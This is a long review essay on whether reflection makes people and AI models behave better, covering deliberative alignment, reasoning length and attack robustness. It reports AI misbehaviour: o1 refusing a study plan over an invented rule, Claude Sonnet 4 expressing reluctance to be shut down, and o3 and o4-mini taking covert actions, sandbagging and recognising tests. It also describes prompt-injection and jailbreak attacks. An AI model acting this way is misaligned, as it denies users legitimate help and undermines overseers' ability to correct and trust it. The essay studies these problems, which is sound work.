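Jonathan Haidt made a more general case against reflection in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued that people usually reach a moral verdict by quick intuition, then reason to defend it to others. On this view, a person reasoning about morality is more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge looking for the truth.

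Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people say at once that this was wrong. When they mention birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminds them that the siblings used contraception and suffered no such damage. Many eventually run out of reasons but do not change their minds. Haidt concluded that their reasons had not produced their judgment, since they kept it after the reasons ran out.

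If he is right, more time to think will usually give people better arguments for the same verdict. But he thought that other people's arguments can trigger new intuitions, and that in rare cases people change their own minds by imagining a situation from another point of view.

One reply is that the people in these interviews had not run out of reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* that many people did not believe the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed. Someone who still expects harm has a good reason to object, even if the interviewer rejects it.

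I find another reply more convincing, because it tests whether reasoning can change the verdict. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave people the same story with either a strong or a weak argument that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. The quality of the argument made little difference when people had to respond immediately, but when they had to think for two minutes first, those given the strong argument were more accepting of the couple than those given the weak one. If reasoning only defended existing verdicts, people should have used the two minutes to reject both arguments.

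This does not show that people would have found the strong argument on their own. They also had nothing to gain from either verdict, whereas a student deciding whether to report a six has a reason to prefer bad arguments. Haidt's view may therefore still be right about much of the reasoning people do when tempted, even if it is wrong about moral reasoning in general.

### What people think about

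*Contemplation and Conversation* (Gunia et al., 2012) is the main evidence that reflection makes people more honest when they have something to gain by lying. Some participants had to choose quickly, some had to think for three minutes first, and others had a short conversation before choosing. Conversations about morality led to more honesty, but conversations about self-interest did not.

The participants' explanations also matched their choices. Those who had told the truth described the situation as a moral one, and those who had lied described it as a matter of self-interest. They may have been reporting what had guided them or justifying what they had done, and we cannot tell which from the explanations alone.

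A more recent study also suggests that content matters more than time. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 people. Each person judged 48 moral dilemmas, which varied in whether acting would do more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbade the action or called for it. This let the researchers estimate separately how much people cared about consequences and about rules, and whether they generally preferred to act or do nothing.

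In all three experiments, people who had to think about the reasons for their answers were more sensitive to moral rules than people who had to rely on intuition. The effect on concern for consequences was inconsistent. These results are hard to reconcile with the influential theory that people follow moral rules out of automatic emotion and weigh consequences through reflection.

The third experiment added a group that reflected on their intuitions instead of their reasons, and this group showed no similar increase. Deliberation time did not explain the effect. Instructions to think harder may therefore do little unless they direct people towards reasons.

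The experiments had no group without instructions, so part of the difference could come from people becoming less sensitive to rules when told to trust their intuition. They also measured judgments about imagined cases, with no reward for a convenient answer, and someone who clearly believes lying is wrong can still falsely report rolling a six.

### Can moral defaults explain the time-pressure results?

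On the default account, experiments on time pressure may conflict simply because their samples contained different proportions of honest people and cheaters. Suppose that, given time to think, 10% of habitually honest people cheat and 20% of habitual cheaters act honestly. In a group of 80 honest people and 20 cheaters, eight people start cheating and four stop, so reflection appears to make people less honest. In a group with 50 of each, five start and ten stop, so reflection appears to make people more honest. With 67 honest people and 33 cheaters, the changes almost cancel out, as they might have done in the die-roll replications.

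But if we don't know who has which default, this explanation can fit an increase in lying, a decrease or no change. It becomes testable only when researchers measure people's defaults separately from the choices they want to explain.

Some existing evidence counts against the default account, which predicts that time to reconsider will lead some honest people to lie and some liars to be honest. When Konrad and colleagues let hurried students reconsider, many honest students switched to lying, but almost no liars switched to honesty. The liars may have been reluctant to give up money they had already claimed, but half the prediction still failed.

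Another difficulty is that honest people answered more slowly than dishonest people in the ambiguous situations of *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*. We might expect the opposite if honesty were effortless for them. However, the task was to say which side of a square contained more red dots, which an honest person has to work out and someone who only wants the money does not.

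The account also treats the default mainly as a property of the person, but Köbis and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that intuition affects lying differently depending on the victim. If both are right, a person's default would have to change with the situation, and researchers would have to measure it separately for each kind of lie.

The most direct test would measure whether people tend to be honest or to cheat in one task, then, days later, randomly assign them to choose quickly or after a delay in a different task. Hurrying should make habitually honest people more honest and habitual cheaters less honest. Yin and Zhang ran a similar test, but all of their participants gave the quick answer first.

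If this account is right and each person makes many choices, time pressure should also produce more people who almost always cheat and more who almost never do, even if the average stays the same. The stress experiment hints that such an effect may be small. In the second round, the standard deviation of cheating was 31 percentage points in the stress group and 29 in the other group, so stress spread people out only a little, if at all.

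Speer and colleagues suggest using magnetic stimulation to strengthen or weaken activity in control-related brain regions while people play the spot-the-difference game. If the default account is right, weakening this activity should make cheaters cheat more and honest people cheat less. If both groups cheated more, or both cheated less, the account would be wrong about what control does.

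## Does teaching a model to reason about its rules make it safer?

Reflection seemed to help people most when it directed them towards reasons. OpenAI's deliberative alignment similarly gives a model the text of its safety rules to reflect on. The first models trained this way gave far fewer unsafe answers to difficult requests than an older OpenAI model did, and they didn't refuse more harmless requests. Letting them reason for longer also made them harder to trick when the rules were clear. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from thinking before answering and how much from better training.

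### How the training works

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method for teaching models to reason about their safety rules in December 2024. Until then, developers had mostly rewarded good answers and left the model to infer the rules behind them. Their paper, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), attributes many safety failures to the fact that models trained the older way had to answer instantly and were never shown the rules.

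The new training starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful without using any safety data. Suppose someone asks this model how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The request is borderline because running the site may be legal, but hiding the payments from the police suggests that something else is illegal.

In the first stage, the developers show the model the request and the relevant safety rules, and tell it to work out which rules apply before answering. The complete rules are very long, so the model sees the full text for one category, here illicit behavior, and brief summaries of the others, according to *Inside Deliberative Alignment* (Rodriguez, 2025), a summary of the research. The rules specify whether to comply, refuse or give a "safe completion", a careful answer to a sensitive question. In one attempt, the model might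 notice the user's wish to avoid the police and refuse. In another, it might assume that the user only wants privacy and recommend a payment method.

Next, a second model, also given the rules, scores each attempt for correctness, helpfulness and compliance. The developers keep only the high-scoring attempts, so they would probably keep the refusal and discard the recommendation.

The third stage is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. The developers remove the rules from the prompt and train the model to produce the surviving reasoning and answer from the request alone. Since the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn what they contain.

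The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many requests and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The judge still has the rules but is now shown only the answers. If it also scored the reasoning, the model might learn to write responsible-looking reasoning and then give an unsafe answer.

No human writes any of the example reasoning or answers. OpenAI published what o1, its first full reasoning model, wrote when a user sent a disguised version of the payment request. The model worked out what the user wanted, considered that the website itself might be legal, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and refused.

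### What changed with o1

The table below compares o1 with GPT-4o, an older model that answers without a chain of reasoning. The figures come from o1's system card (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report published with the model.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, standard test | 1% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers, harder test | 28.7% | 8% |
| Unsafe answers, toxic conversations with real users | 5.5% | 2% |
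| Harmless requests refused, standard test | 9% | 7% |
| Harmless requests refused, when they only sound dangerous | 7.6% | 6% |
| Unsafe answers, images with text | 1% | 4% |
| Harmless requests refused, images with text | 52% | 4% |

On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, so it was not just more cautious. With images, GPT-4o refused about half of all harmless requests. o1 refused almost none of them but gave slightly more unsafe answers, which is probably a good tradeoff.

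Results did not improve with every version. o1-preview, released a few months before o1, gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of the harder requests and refused 2.4% of the ones that only sounded dangerous. The finished o1 did slightly worse on both measures.

Reasoning about rules also made a new kind of mistake possible, in which the model refuses because of a rule that doesn't exist. In one case, a user wanted help writing a study plan for a Chinese university. o1 reasoned that universities warn applicants against using AI to cheat, concluded that it wasn't allowed to help, and declined. An automated monitor found that o1-preview had withheld information because of an invented rule in only 0.09% of about 100,000 responses.

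These comparisons can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in other ways. It had much more training in reasoning of every kind, and OpenAI had separately taught it which instructions take priority when they conflict. It had also inherited the company's earlier refusal training.

Guan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect with ablations, experiments that remove part of a process to see what it contributes. In their paper's introduction, reproduced in *LLMs之o3*, they report that fine-tuning on the example reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning about safety. Both stages appear to matter, but both are forms of training, so removing one does not show what the model gains by thinking when a request arrives.

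### What smaller models keep from before

Researchers outside OpenAI have had less impressive results using the method on small open models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller models as students, which learned to imitate the teachers' reasoning. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves, but they did not reliably produce safer students.

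The student models still gave unsafe answers after learning to reason about safety. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had led to an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight responses were safe, so whether a student model answered safely depended partly on chance.

Inside the network, the unsafe responses also looked more like the original student model, before its safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from eight responses, the one that least resembled the original model. On three tests, this cut harmful compliance by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% relative to taking a single response. The method also helped after reinforcement learning, so this stage of training had not removed the older behavior.

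Part of this effect may come from the selection method, which would favor refusals, appropriate or not, if they look less like the original model's writing than helpful answers do. Pathmanathan and Huang measured usefulness with tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, which would not show whether the models refused harmless requests. Scores on those tests still fell by about 8% and 11%. The student models were also very small by current standards and learned from another model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI's model learned from its own.

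### More reasoning and fewer successful attacks

A cleaner way to study thinking is to vary only how long one trained model reasons. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked the models in several ways and measured how often the attacks worked at different amounts of reasoning.

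The usual defense is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. It works poorly against attacks nobody has thought of. Zaremba and colleagues instead asked models to reason more, without using adversarial training for the tasks they studied or telling the models what kind of attack to expect.

Most of the tasks had clear rules. In some, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text meant to make it give a wrong answer. For attacks of any given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In another task, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions, and with enough reasoning the attacks failed completely in most settings.

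Longer reasoning also made responses to harmful requests safer when attackers used well-known tricks. The researchers combined 60 such requests with 35 tricks and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

Human attackers also found the model harder to beat when it reasoned for longer, but they still succeeded. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's rules without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average came from only about 20 successful attacks, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain. When the researchers reused attacks that had worked at other levels, 36% succeeded at the lowest level and 19% still succeeded at the highest.

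Zaremba and colleagues list several exceptions, and the most important concerns ambiguous rules. When an automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Often the reworded request no longer clearly broke any rule, so the model had no firm reason to refuse, and reasoning for longer could not give it one. In one example from a related test, the automated grader marked an answer about plagiarism as harmful, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

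This exception covers much of what a real chatbot has to decide. A rule against giving the answer "42" is easy to apply, but a rule against helping people commit crimes requires the model to judge how much detail is too much. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who applies laws that other people have written. More time to reason may help the model apply its rules better, but it won't fix a badly written rule.

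Some reasoning is also unproductive. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks were more likely to succeed in the longest 5% of responses than in those of typical length. The model seemed to get stuck in loops. This fits the earlier warning about observed length, since requesting more reasoning still helped on average. It also means that an attacker could try to waste a model's reasoning on something irrelevant.

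An attacker can also try to cut the reasoning short. The researchers found one such attack that worked often on o1-mini and much less often on o1-preview. A safety method that depends on reasoning fails if an attacker can prevent the reasoning, although developers can at least watch for responses with suspiciously little reasoning.

In a few cases, the attacks' success rate rose at first as the model reasoned more, then fell towards zero. With very little reasoning, the model failed to follow the attacker's more complicated instructions, so the attack failed by accident.

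Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same general benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when attackers could see or access the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust. OpenAI's results do not cover this situation because it hides its models' raw reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of that model's reasoning.

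### A test against covert misbehavior

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tried the method on a safety problem other than refusing harmful requests. They wanted to know whether it could stop a model from secretly misbehaving while carrying out a task.

The researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, such as by sabotaging work or doing badly on a test on purpose. They trained versions of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to recall and apply a short list of principles. One principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and another forbids using any rationalization, including an appeal to a greater good, to override the rest.

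In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the training covered only one type of misbehavior, secretly breaking rules. The models were then tested for many more types in 26 evaluations that other researchers had built separately, with situations quite unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction.

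The drop was much smaller on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have fixed code when it hadn't. On these prompts, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two results differently, so they are not directly comparable, and the company says it doesn't fully understand the gap.

One possible reason is that the models recognized the artificial tests. A model that knows it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate at which the models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose after the training, from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. The researchers also edited o3's reasoning to add or remove such remarks. Adding them reduced covert actions and removing them had the opposite effect, so recognizing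 a test affects behavior.

In o3, covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while mentions of being tested rose by only 2.2 points. Even if every extra mention had prevented a covert action, that would account for less than a fifth of the drop. In o4-mini, it would account for just over half. But a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, and reading its reasoning can't show how often that happens.

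The problem is likely to grow. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at improving capabilities, the share of responses that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. More capable models may therefore look safer in tests even if they are not safer.

In some of the remaining failures, a model took a covert action without considering its principles at all. In others it considered them and acted covertly anyway, and in a few very rare cases it made up principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. Further training in skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model began to treat the principles a little more like suggestions.

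### Reasoning in the service of the wrong goal

Careful reasoning about rules is only useful if the model tries to follow them. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the method works well for deciding which requests to refuse, but argues that it helps a well-intentioned model avoid mistakes, while a model with bad aims would use the same reasoning to pursue those aims more effectively. Speer and colleagues have a similar theory about people, in which mental control helps cheaters be honest but helps honest people cheat.

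OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a mild version of this worry. They trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of secretly sabotaging its supposed successor, then gave it the same training against covert actions. The training mostly suppressed the goal, but when they searched harder, they still found cases of the model pursuing it. Fine-tuning seems to have produced almost all of the reduction, with reinforcement learning removing the last few percentage points.

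That counts against the strongest form of the objection, since the method improved a model that started with a bad aim. But the researchers had instilled that aim through ordinary training, and they had not taught the model to resist its removal. A model that understood the purpose of the training might pretend to accept its new principles. Apollo Research concludes that the method, as tested, is not sufficient for future models.

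### Later models and other developers

OpenAI has kept using deliberative alignment. In October 2025, it listed the method as part of its safety training, along with a newer one called safe completion. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series.

More recent models appear safer in some respects. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. It also found that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and includes a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded.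 So a year after the experiment with Apollo Research, OpenAI still has trouble telling whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well outside them.

These reports contain little evidence about whether reasoning itself makes the newer models safer. OpenAI published curves of GPT-5.6's performance against reasoning effort. But in an August 2026 update about the model, OpenAI said it runs all safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those. This is a sensible way to test ordinary use, but it can't show whether more reasoning would make the model safer.

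OpenAI also doesn't seem to think that sensitive conversations always need long reasoning. It had been sending messages from people in acute distress to reasoning models. By October 2025, it was planning to send many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that people would get a helpful response sooner.

Anthropic's older method, Constitutional AI, also relies on written principles, and Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes OpenAI's method as Constitutional AI with a chain of thought added. In the original version of Constitutional AI, the principles help label the training data, but the model does not learn to recall them while answering. Academic groups have copied OpenAI's approach more closely. *Beyond SFT* (2025) lists several projects, including STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, that fine-tune open models on long chains of reasoning about safety. Some reasoning-based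 safety training has made models refuse more harmless requests.

### Is it the thinking or the training?

Deliberative alignment could make a model safer in two ways. The model may use its reasoning to consult the rules when a request arrives, in which case cutting the reasoning short should make it less safe. Or the training examples may be better, because they explain each decision and a judge has removed the bad ones. The model would then be safer even when it answered without reasoning first.

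Zaremba and colleagues provide the best evidence that reasoning itself makes models safer. In each comparison, they kept the model and its training the same and varied only how much the model reasoned, so better training cannot explain why attacks failed more often. But their results are strongest for simple, artificial rules and weakest for the ambiguous requests that safety training mainly has to deal with.

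The benefits of training and reasoning also seem to depend on each other. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning protected models more when training had already made them robust, and that differences in model size did not explain the pattern. If that holds generally, deliberative alignment may work partly by making later reasoning more useful, since a model that has never learned the rules has little to draw on when it reasons.

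Training on reasoning may change how a model refuses. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They found that how the models computed a refusal internally depended on the training method as well as the safety data. Training on examples with reasoning might therefore have a lasting effect on a model that is present before it writes any reasoning.

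Researchers could directly test whether safety gains come from training on reasoning or from reasoning before answering. They would train two copies of a model on the same requests and final answers, but include the reasoning for only one copy. They would then test both with reasoning switched on and off, counting harmful compliance and over-refusal each time. If the copy trained on reasoning were safer even with reasoning off, much of the gain would be due to the training material. An advantage that appeared only with reasoning on would be due largely to the model's reasoning before it answers.

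The second result would still need careful interpretation. A model that has always reasoned before answering may do badly without reasoning because the situation is unfamiliar, rather than because it needed to consult its rules. Comparing no reasoning, short reasoning and long reasoning would help separate these explanations.

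## When does longer thinking make a model less safe?

Longer thinking seems to make a model less safe mainly when the model would have refused immediately but instead reasons its way to complying. The clearest cases are small open models that refuse most harmful requests with reasoning off but fulfil many of them with reasoning on. A better-known result, in which a Claude model became less willing to accept shutdown with longer reasoning, is weaker evidence. In some other tests, more reasoning made models safer.

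### Too much thought about easy questions

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. They tested nine models from 2025. When they set a reasoning budget, they told the model in capital letters to use all of it. On some tasks, they also tried telling the model it could stop early.

One of the counting questions, about an apple and an orange, includes a friend's irrelevant riddle giving a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly all such questions right. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. The Claude models became less accurate even when they were told they could stop early. The irrelevant mathematics had little effect on OpenAI's o3.

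In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the riddle and tried to fit the 61% into the calculation. Something similar happened when models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving models a few examples of real students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

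On ordinary school arithmetic, accuracy hardly changed with reasoning length, although the models also wrote less on those problems. On logic puzzles, when no particular length was requested, all nine models did worse on the attempts with the longest reasoning. Asking for more reasoning gave mixed results.

None of these tasks measures safety, but they show that extra reasoning can do harm when a model has nothing left to work out and starts using material it should ignore.

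### Questions about being switched off

Gema and colleagues tested safety with 15 sets of multiple-choice questions that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2023. The sets cover subjects such as seeking power, accepting changes to one's goals and being shut down. In one of the 953 questions in the shutdown set, the model has to choose between saying it would mind if its developers turned it off and saying it wouldn't.

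As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek R1. The test had so many questions that a fall of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The wording of Sonnet 4's answers also changed with the reasoning budget. In Gema and colleagues' summary of the work, a typical answer without reasoning is "I don't have a sense of self-preservation or fear of discontinuation". With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the model expressed some preference for continuing but tended to discuss shutdown in practical terms, as a business decision. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote of "a deep reluctance about the possibility of no longer being able to interact".

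In one published example, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model. With the small budget, Sonnet 4 accepted this because users would get better help. With the large budget, it first reached the same answer, but after further reflection said it was not okay with the idea. The instruction to use every token may have contributed, because a model that has answered a one-line question but must write thousands more tokens will probably start looking for reasons to doubt its answer.

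Gema and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from this result. They concentrated on the shutdown questions because the trends there were clearest, and results on most of the other question sets were flat or noisy. Only Sonnet 4 became consistently less accepting of shutdown. Some models did worse on questions about accepting changes to their goals when reasoning was on, but reasoning for longer made little further difference. Nine models and 15 question sets make 135 combinations, so we should expect a few striking trends by chance. The fall in Sonnet 4's score is probably real, but it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

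The questions are also about what a model would mind, which can differ from what it would do. A person can mind losing a job and still hand over the keys on the last day. Similarly, a model might express reluctance but shut down without resisting, or claim not to care and then interfere with the shutdown.

### A worse answer or a less scripted one?

Sonnet 4's longer answers may not have been worse. Its flat denials of a wish to survive may be lines it learned in training and repeats when it has no room to think. If so, longer reasoning lets the model depart from those lines rather than creating a wish to survive.

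The unplugging example gives this reading some support. Sonnet 4 changed its answer partly because the question asked how it *felt* about the idea, not whether the idea was good. That is a fair interpretation of the question, but the resulting answer counts as a failure on the test. If the model does have something like a preference for continuing, the longer answer is more honest. Developers should want to hear it, because reluctance to be shut down is more dangerous when it is hidden.

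However, not all the short answers were scripted. In another published example, Sonnet 4 had reasoning switched off but still used its visible answer to discuss its uncertainty about its own experience. It then chose the option of not minding, which it said "reflects less certainty about having strong preferences". The condition without reasoning therefore also contained some deliberation.

A longer answer is also not necessarily truer. Models learn from human writing, and people who write at length about their own deaths seldom welcome them. A long introspective passage might drift towards reluctance for that reason alone. Sonnet 4's answers often included doubts about whether its preference was real or simulated.

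More answers to the same questions would not settle this. Researchers could run a better test by giving a model a task, interrupting it with a shutdown, and comparing what it does at different levels of reasoning. If it interfered with the shutdown more often after thinking for longer, that would be a safety problem under either reading.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that more reasoning consistently reduced self-preservation bias. The paper measured this bias by how much a model's judgment depended on its role in dilemmas where a successor might replace a model. In one comparison, removing reasoning roughly doubled the bias, from 41.6% to 85.6%.

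The two results are compatible. Consistency between roles is partly a matter of logic, so reasoning can help a model find the right answer, whereas a model can't work out from the shutdown questions whether it minds being shut down. But being tested may also explain part of the improvement. Longer reasoning led some models to recognize that they were being tested for self-preservation, and reasoning models showed much less bias when the prompt contained signs of an evaluation. OpenAI and Apollo Research had the same difficulty when they measured covert actions.

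### Models that refuse until they start to reason

The strongest evidence that reasoning can make a model less safe involves ordinary harmful requests. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek trained existing open models to imitate R1's reasoning.

The table below gives their harmful compliance rates with reasoning on and off. The plain requests come from the StrongReject test, and the disguised ones, which use tricks to get round a model's rules, come from WildJailbreak. The last column gives the share of problems from a difficult mathematics competition that each model solved.

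| | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, reasoning on | 70.9% | 79.6% | 50.0% |
| 7B model, reasoning off | 3.1% | 24.8% | 19.3% |
| 8B model, reasoning on | 32.3% | 71.1% | 40.0% |
| 8B model, reasoning off | 3.6% | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| 14B model, reasoning on | 53.7% | 66.8% | 56.7% |
| 14B model, reasoning off | 0.5% | 14.5% | 21.1% |

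Switching reasoning off prevented most of the harmful answers but cost the models more than half of their success in mathematics.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the reasoning in steps, from 1,024 tokens to a handful. On plain requests, harmful compliance fell at nearly every step and was lowest with reasoning off. On disguised requests, compliance stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 (about 24 words) and dropped sharply only near zero. For those requests, whether the model reasoned at all mattered much more than how long it reasoned.

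The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI judge decided which answers were harmful. With a different judge, the 8B model's harmful compliance on the plain requests was 52.9% instead of 32.3%. Most of the gaps in the table are far too large for the choice of judge to explain. A more serious problem is that the comparison does not include harmless requests, so some of the difference may be over-refusal.

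An earlier study, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the relationship is not linear. It tested six distilled R1 models under four conditions: normal reasoning, an empty reasoning section, one short sentence of supplied reasoning, and forced longer reasoning. In the last condition, the researchers made the models continue whenever they would have stopped, sometimes by adding "Wait", up to a limit of ten continuations or 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The table gives the share of unsafe responses to 310 plain harmful requests for two of the models.

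| | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One short sentence | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Normal reasoning | 63.6% | 44.7% |
| Forced longer reasoning | 57.8% | 13.1% |

The short sentence told the model it could answer without thinking much, which if anything should have made it more likely to comply. The model still gave far fewer unsafe responses than it did with normal reasoning.

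Forcing longer reasoning also made all six models safer than normal, although the gains on disguised requests were mostly small. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra length gave the models a chance to detect where their reasoning was leading. Alternatively, the word "Wait" may have prompted the models to reconsider, in which case it may have helped more than the extra length did.

They also found that unsafe responses tend to be longer than safe ones. This is poor evidence that length causes harm. Harmful instructions can take pages while a refusal takes a sentence or two, so the same pattern would appear even if the length of the reasoning had no effect.

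### Why reasoning can undo a refusal

The distilled models seem to retain much of their ability to refuse harmful requests until they start reasoning. Models trained to reason on harmless tasks such as mathematics can produce reasoning that leads them to comply with harmful requests. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* also attributes part of the problem to the reasoning itself.

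Training a model to reason at length can also make it less safe. Jiang and colleagues compared the 70B distilled model with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model DeepSeek had built it from. An AI judge more often chose the original model's response as the safer one. Learning to write long reasoning had therefore weakened some of the model's original safety training.

The damage does not seem to be inherent to reasoning, because Chen and colleagues undid most of it. They recorded which requests each model refused with reasoning off, then trained the model to make the same decisions before it began to reason. With reasoning back on, the 7B model's harmful compliance on plain requests fell from 70.9% to 3.4%, while its mathematics score fell only from 50% to 46%. In a related version of the training, where the model also learned from a second model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.0% to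 11.4%, so some of the gain came from greater caution.

These findings also help explain why longer reasoning made OpenAI's models harder to attack. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to think about safety rules, whereas the distilled models had learned to reason at length but not to use that reasoning to check a request.

The effect of longer thinking also depends on the type of request. If someone openly asks how to trick people out of their banking details, the harm is clear from the start, and further thought can do little except produce excuses for helping. But sometimes a model has to think to see the harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose a model had to piece together from scattered information. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

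These results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The distilled R1 models date from early 2025 and are small by current standards. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the comparison on its newest models because they can't switch off the reasoning.

They can still vary the effort setting, but *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) warns that settings with the same name work differently across models. The paper also cites a comparison of AI agents in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. The comparison measured ability, not safety, but it shows that more reasoning can still make newer systems perform worse.

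### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

A model that gives more unsafe answers after long reasoning might have settled on a bad aim, or it might just have become erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by asking models the same questions many times. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

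Suppose two models answer ten questions many times each, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both are wrong 20% of the time. The first always gets the same two questions wrong and the other eight right. The second gets each question wrong one time in five, so its average score on each is 0.8. Its squared bias on each question is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

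| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two questions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each question one time in five | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

If we ask each question five times and take the majority answer, the second model will be right about 94% of the time, while the first will still be right only 80% of the time, however often we ask.

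Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, programming and the same set of safety questions Gema and colleagues used. On questions where models reasoned for longer, more of their error came from variance.

Difficulty could explain that result, so for science and programming the researchers also compared attempts at the same problem. Attempts with longer reasoning or more steps were about as accurate as shorter ones, but much more of their error came from variance. The evidence for the safety questions comes mainly from comparing different questions, so difficulty could still explain the result there.

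Although longer reasoning was associated with more incoherence, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence on the science questions in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore often be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause. The researchers suggest that a larger budget helps because it gives the model more opportunity to go back and correct itself.

This analysis could change how we read the shutdown result. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and rejecting disconnection on almost every attempt. This example isn't typical, because the researchers chose it for having among the highest variance. Still, Sonnet 4's score after long reasoning was 47%, close to the 50% expected from a model choosing at random between accepting and rejecting shutdown. That average could come from a model that firmly objects to some kinds of shutdown and accepts others,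 or from one that has no settled view. The first would be more worrying, because the model might act on a stable preference.

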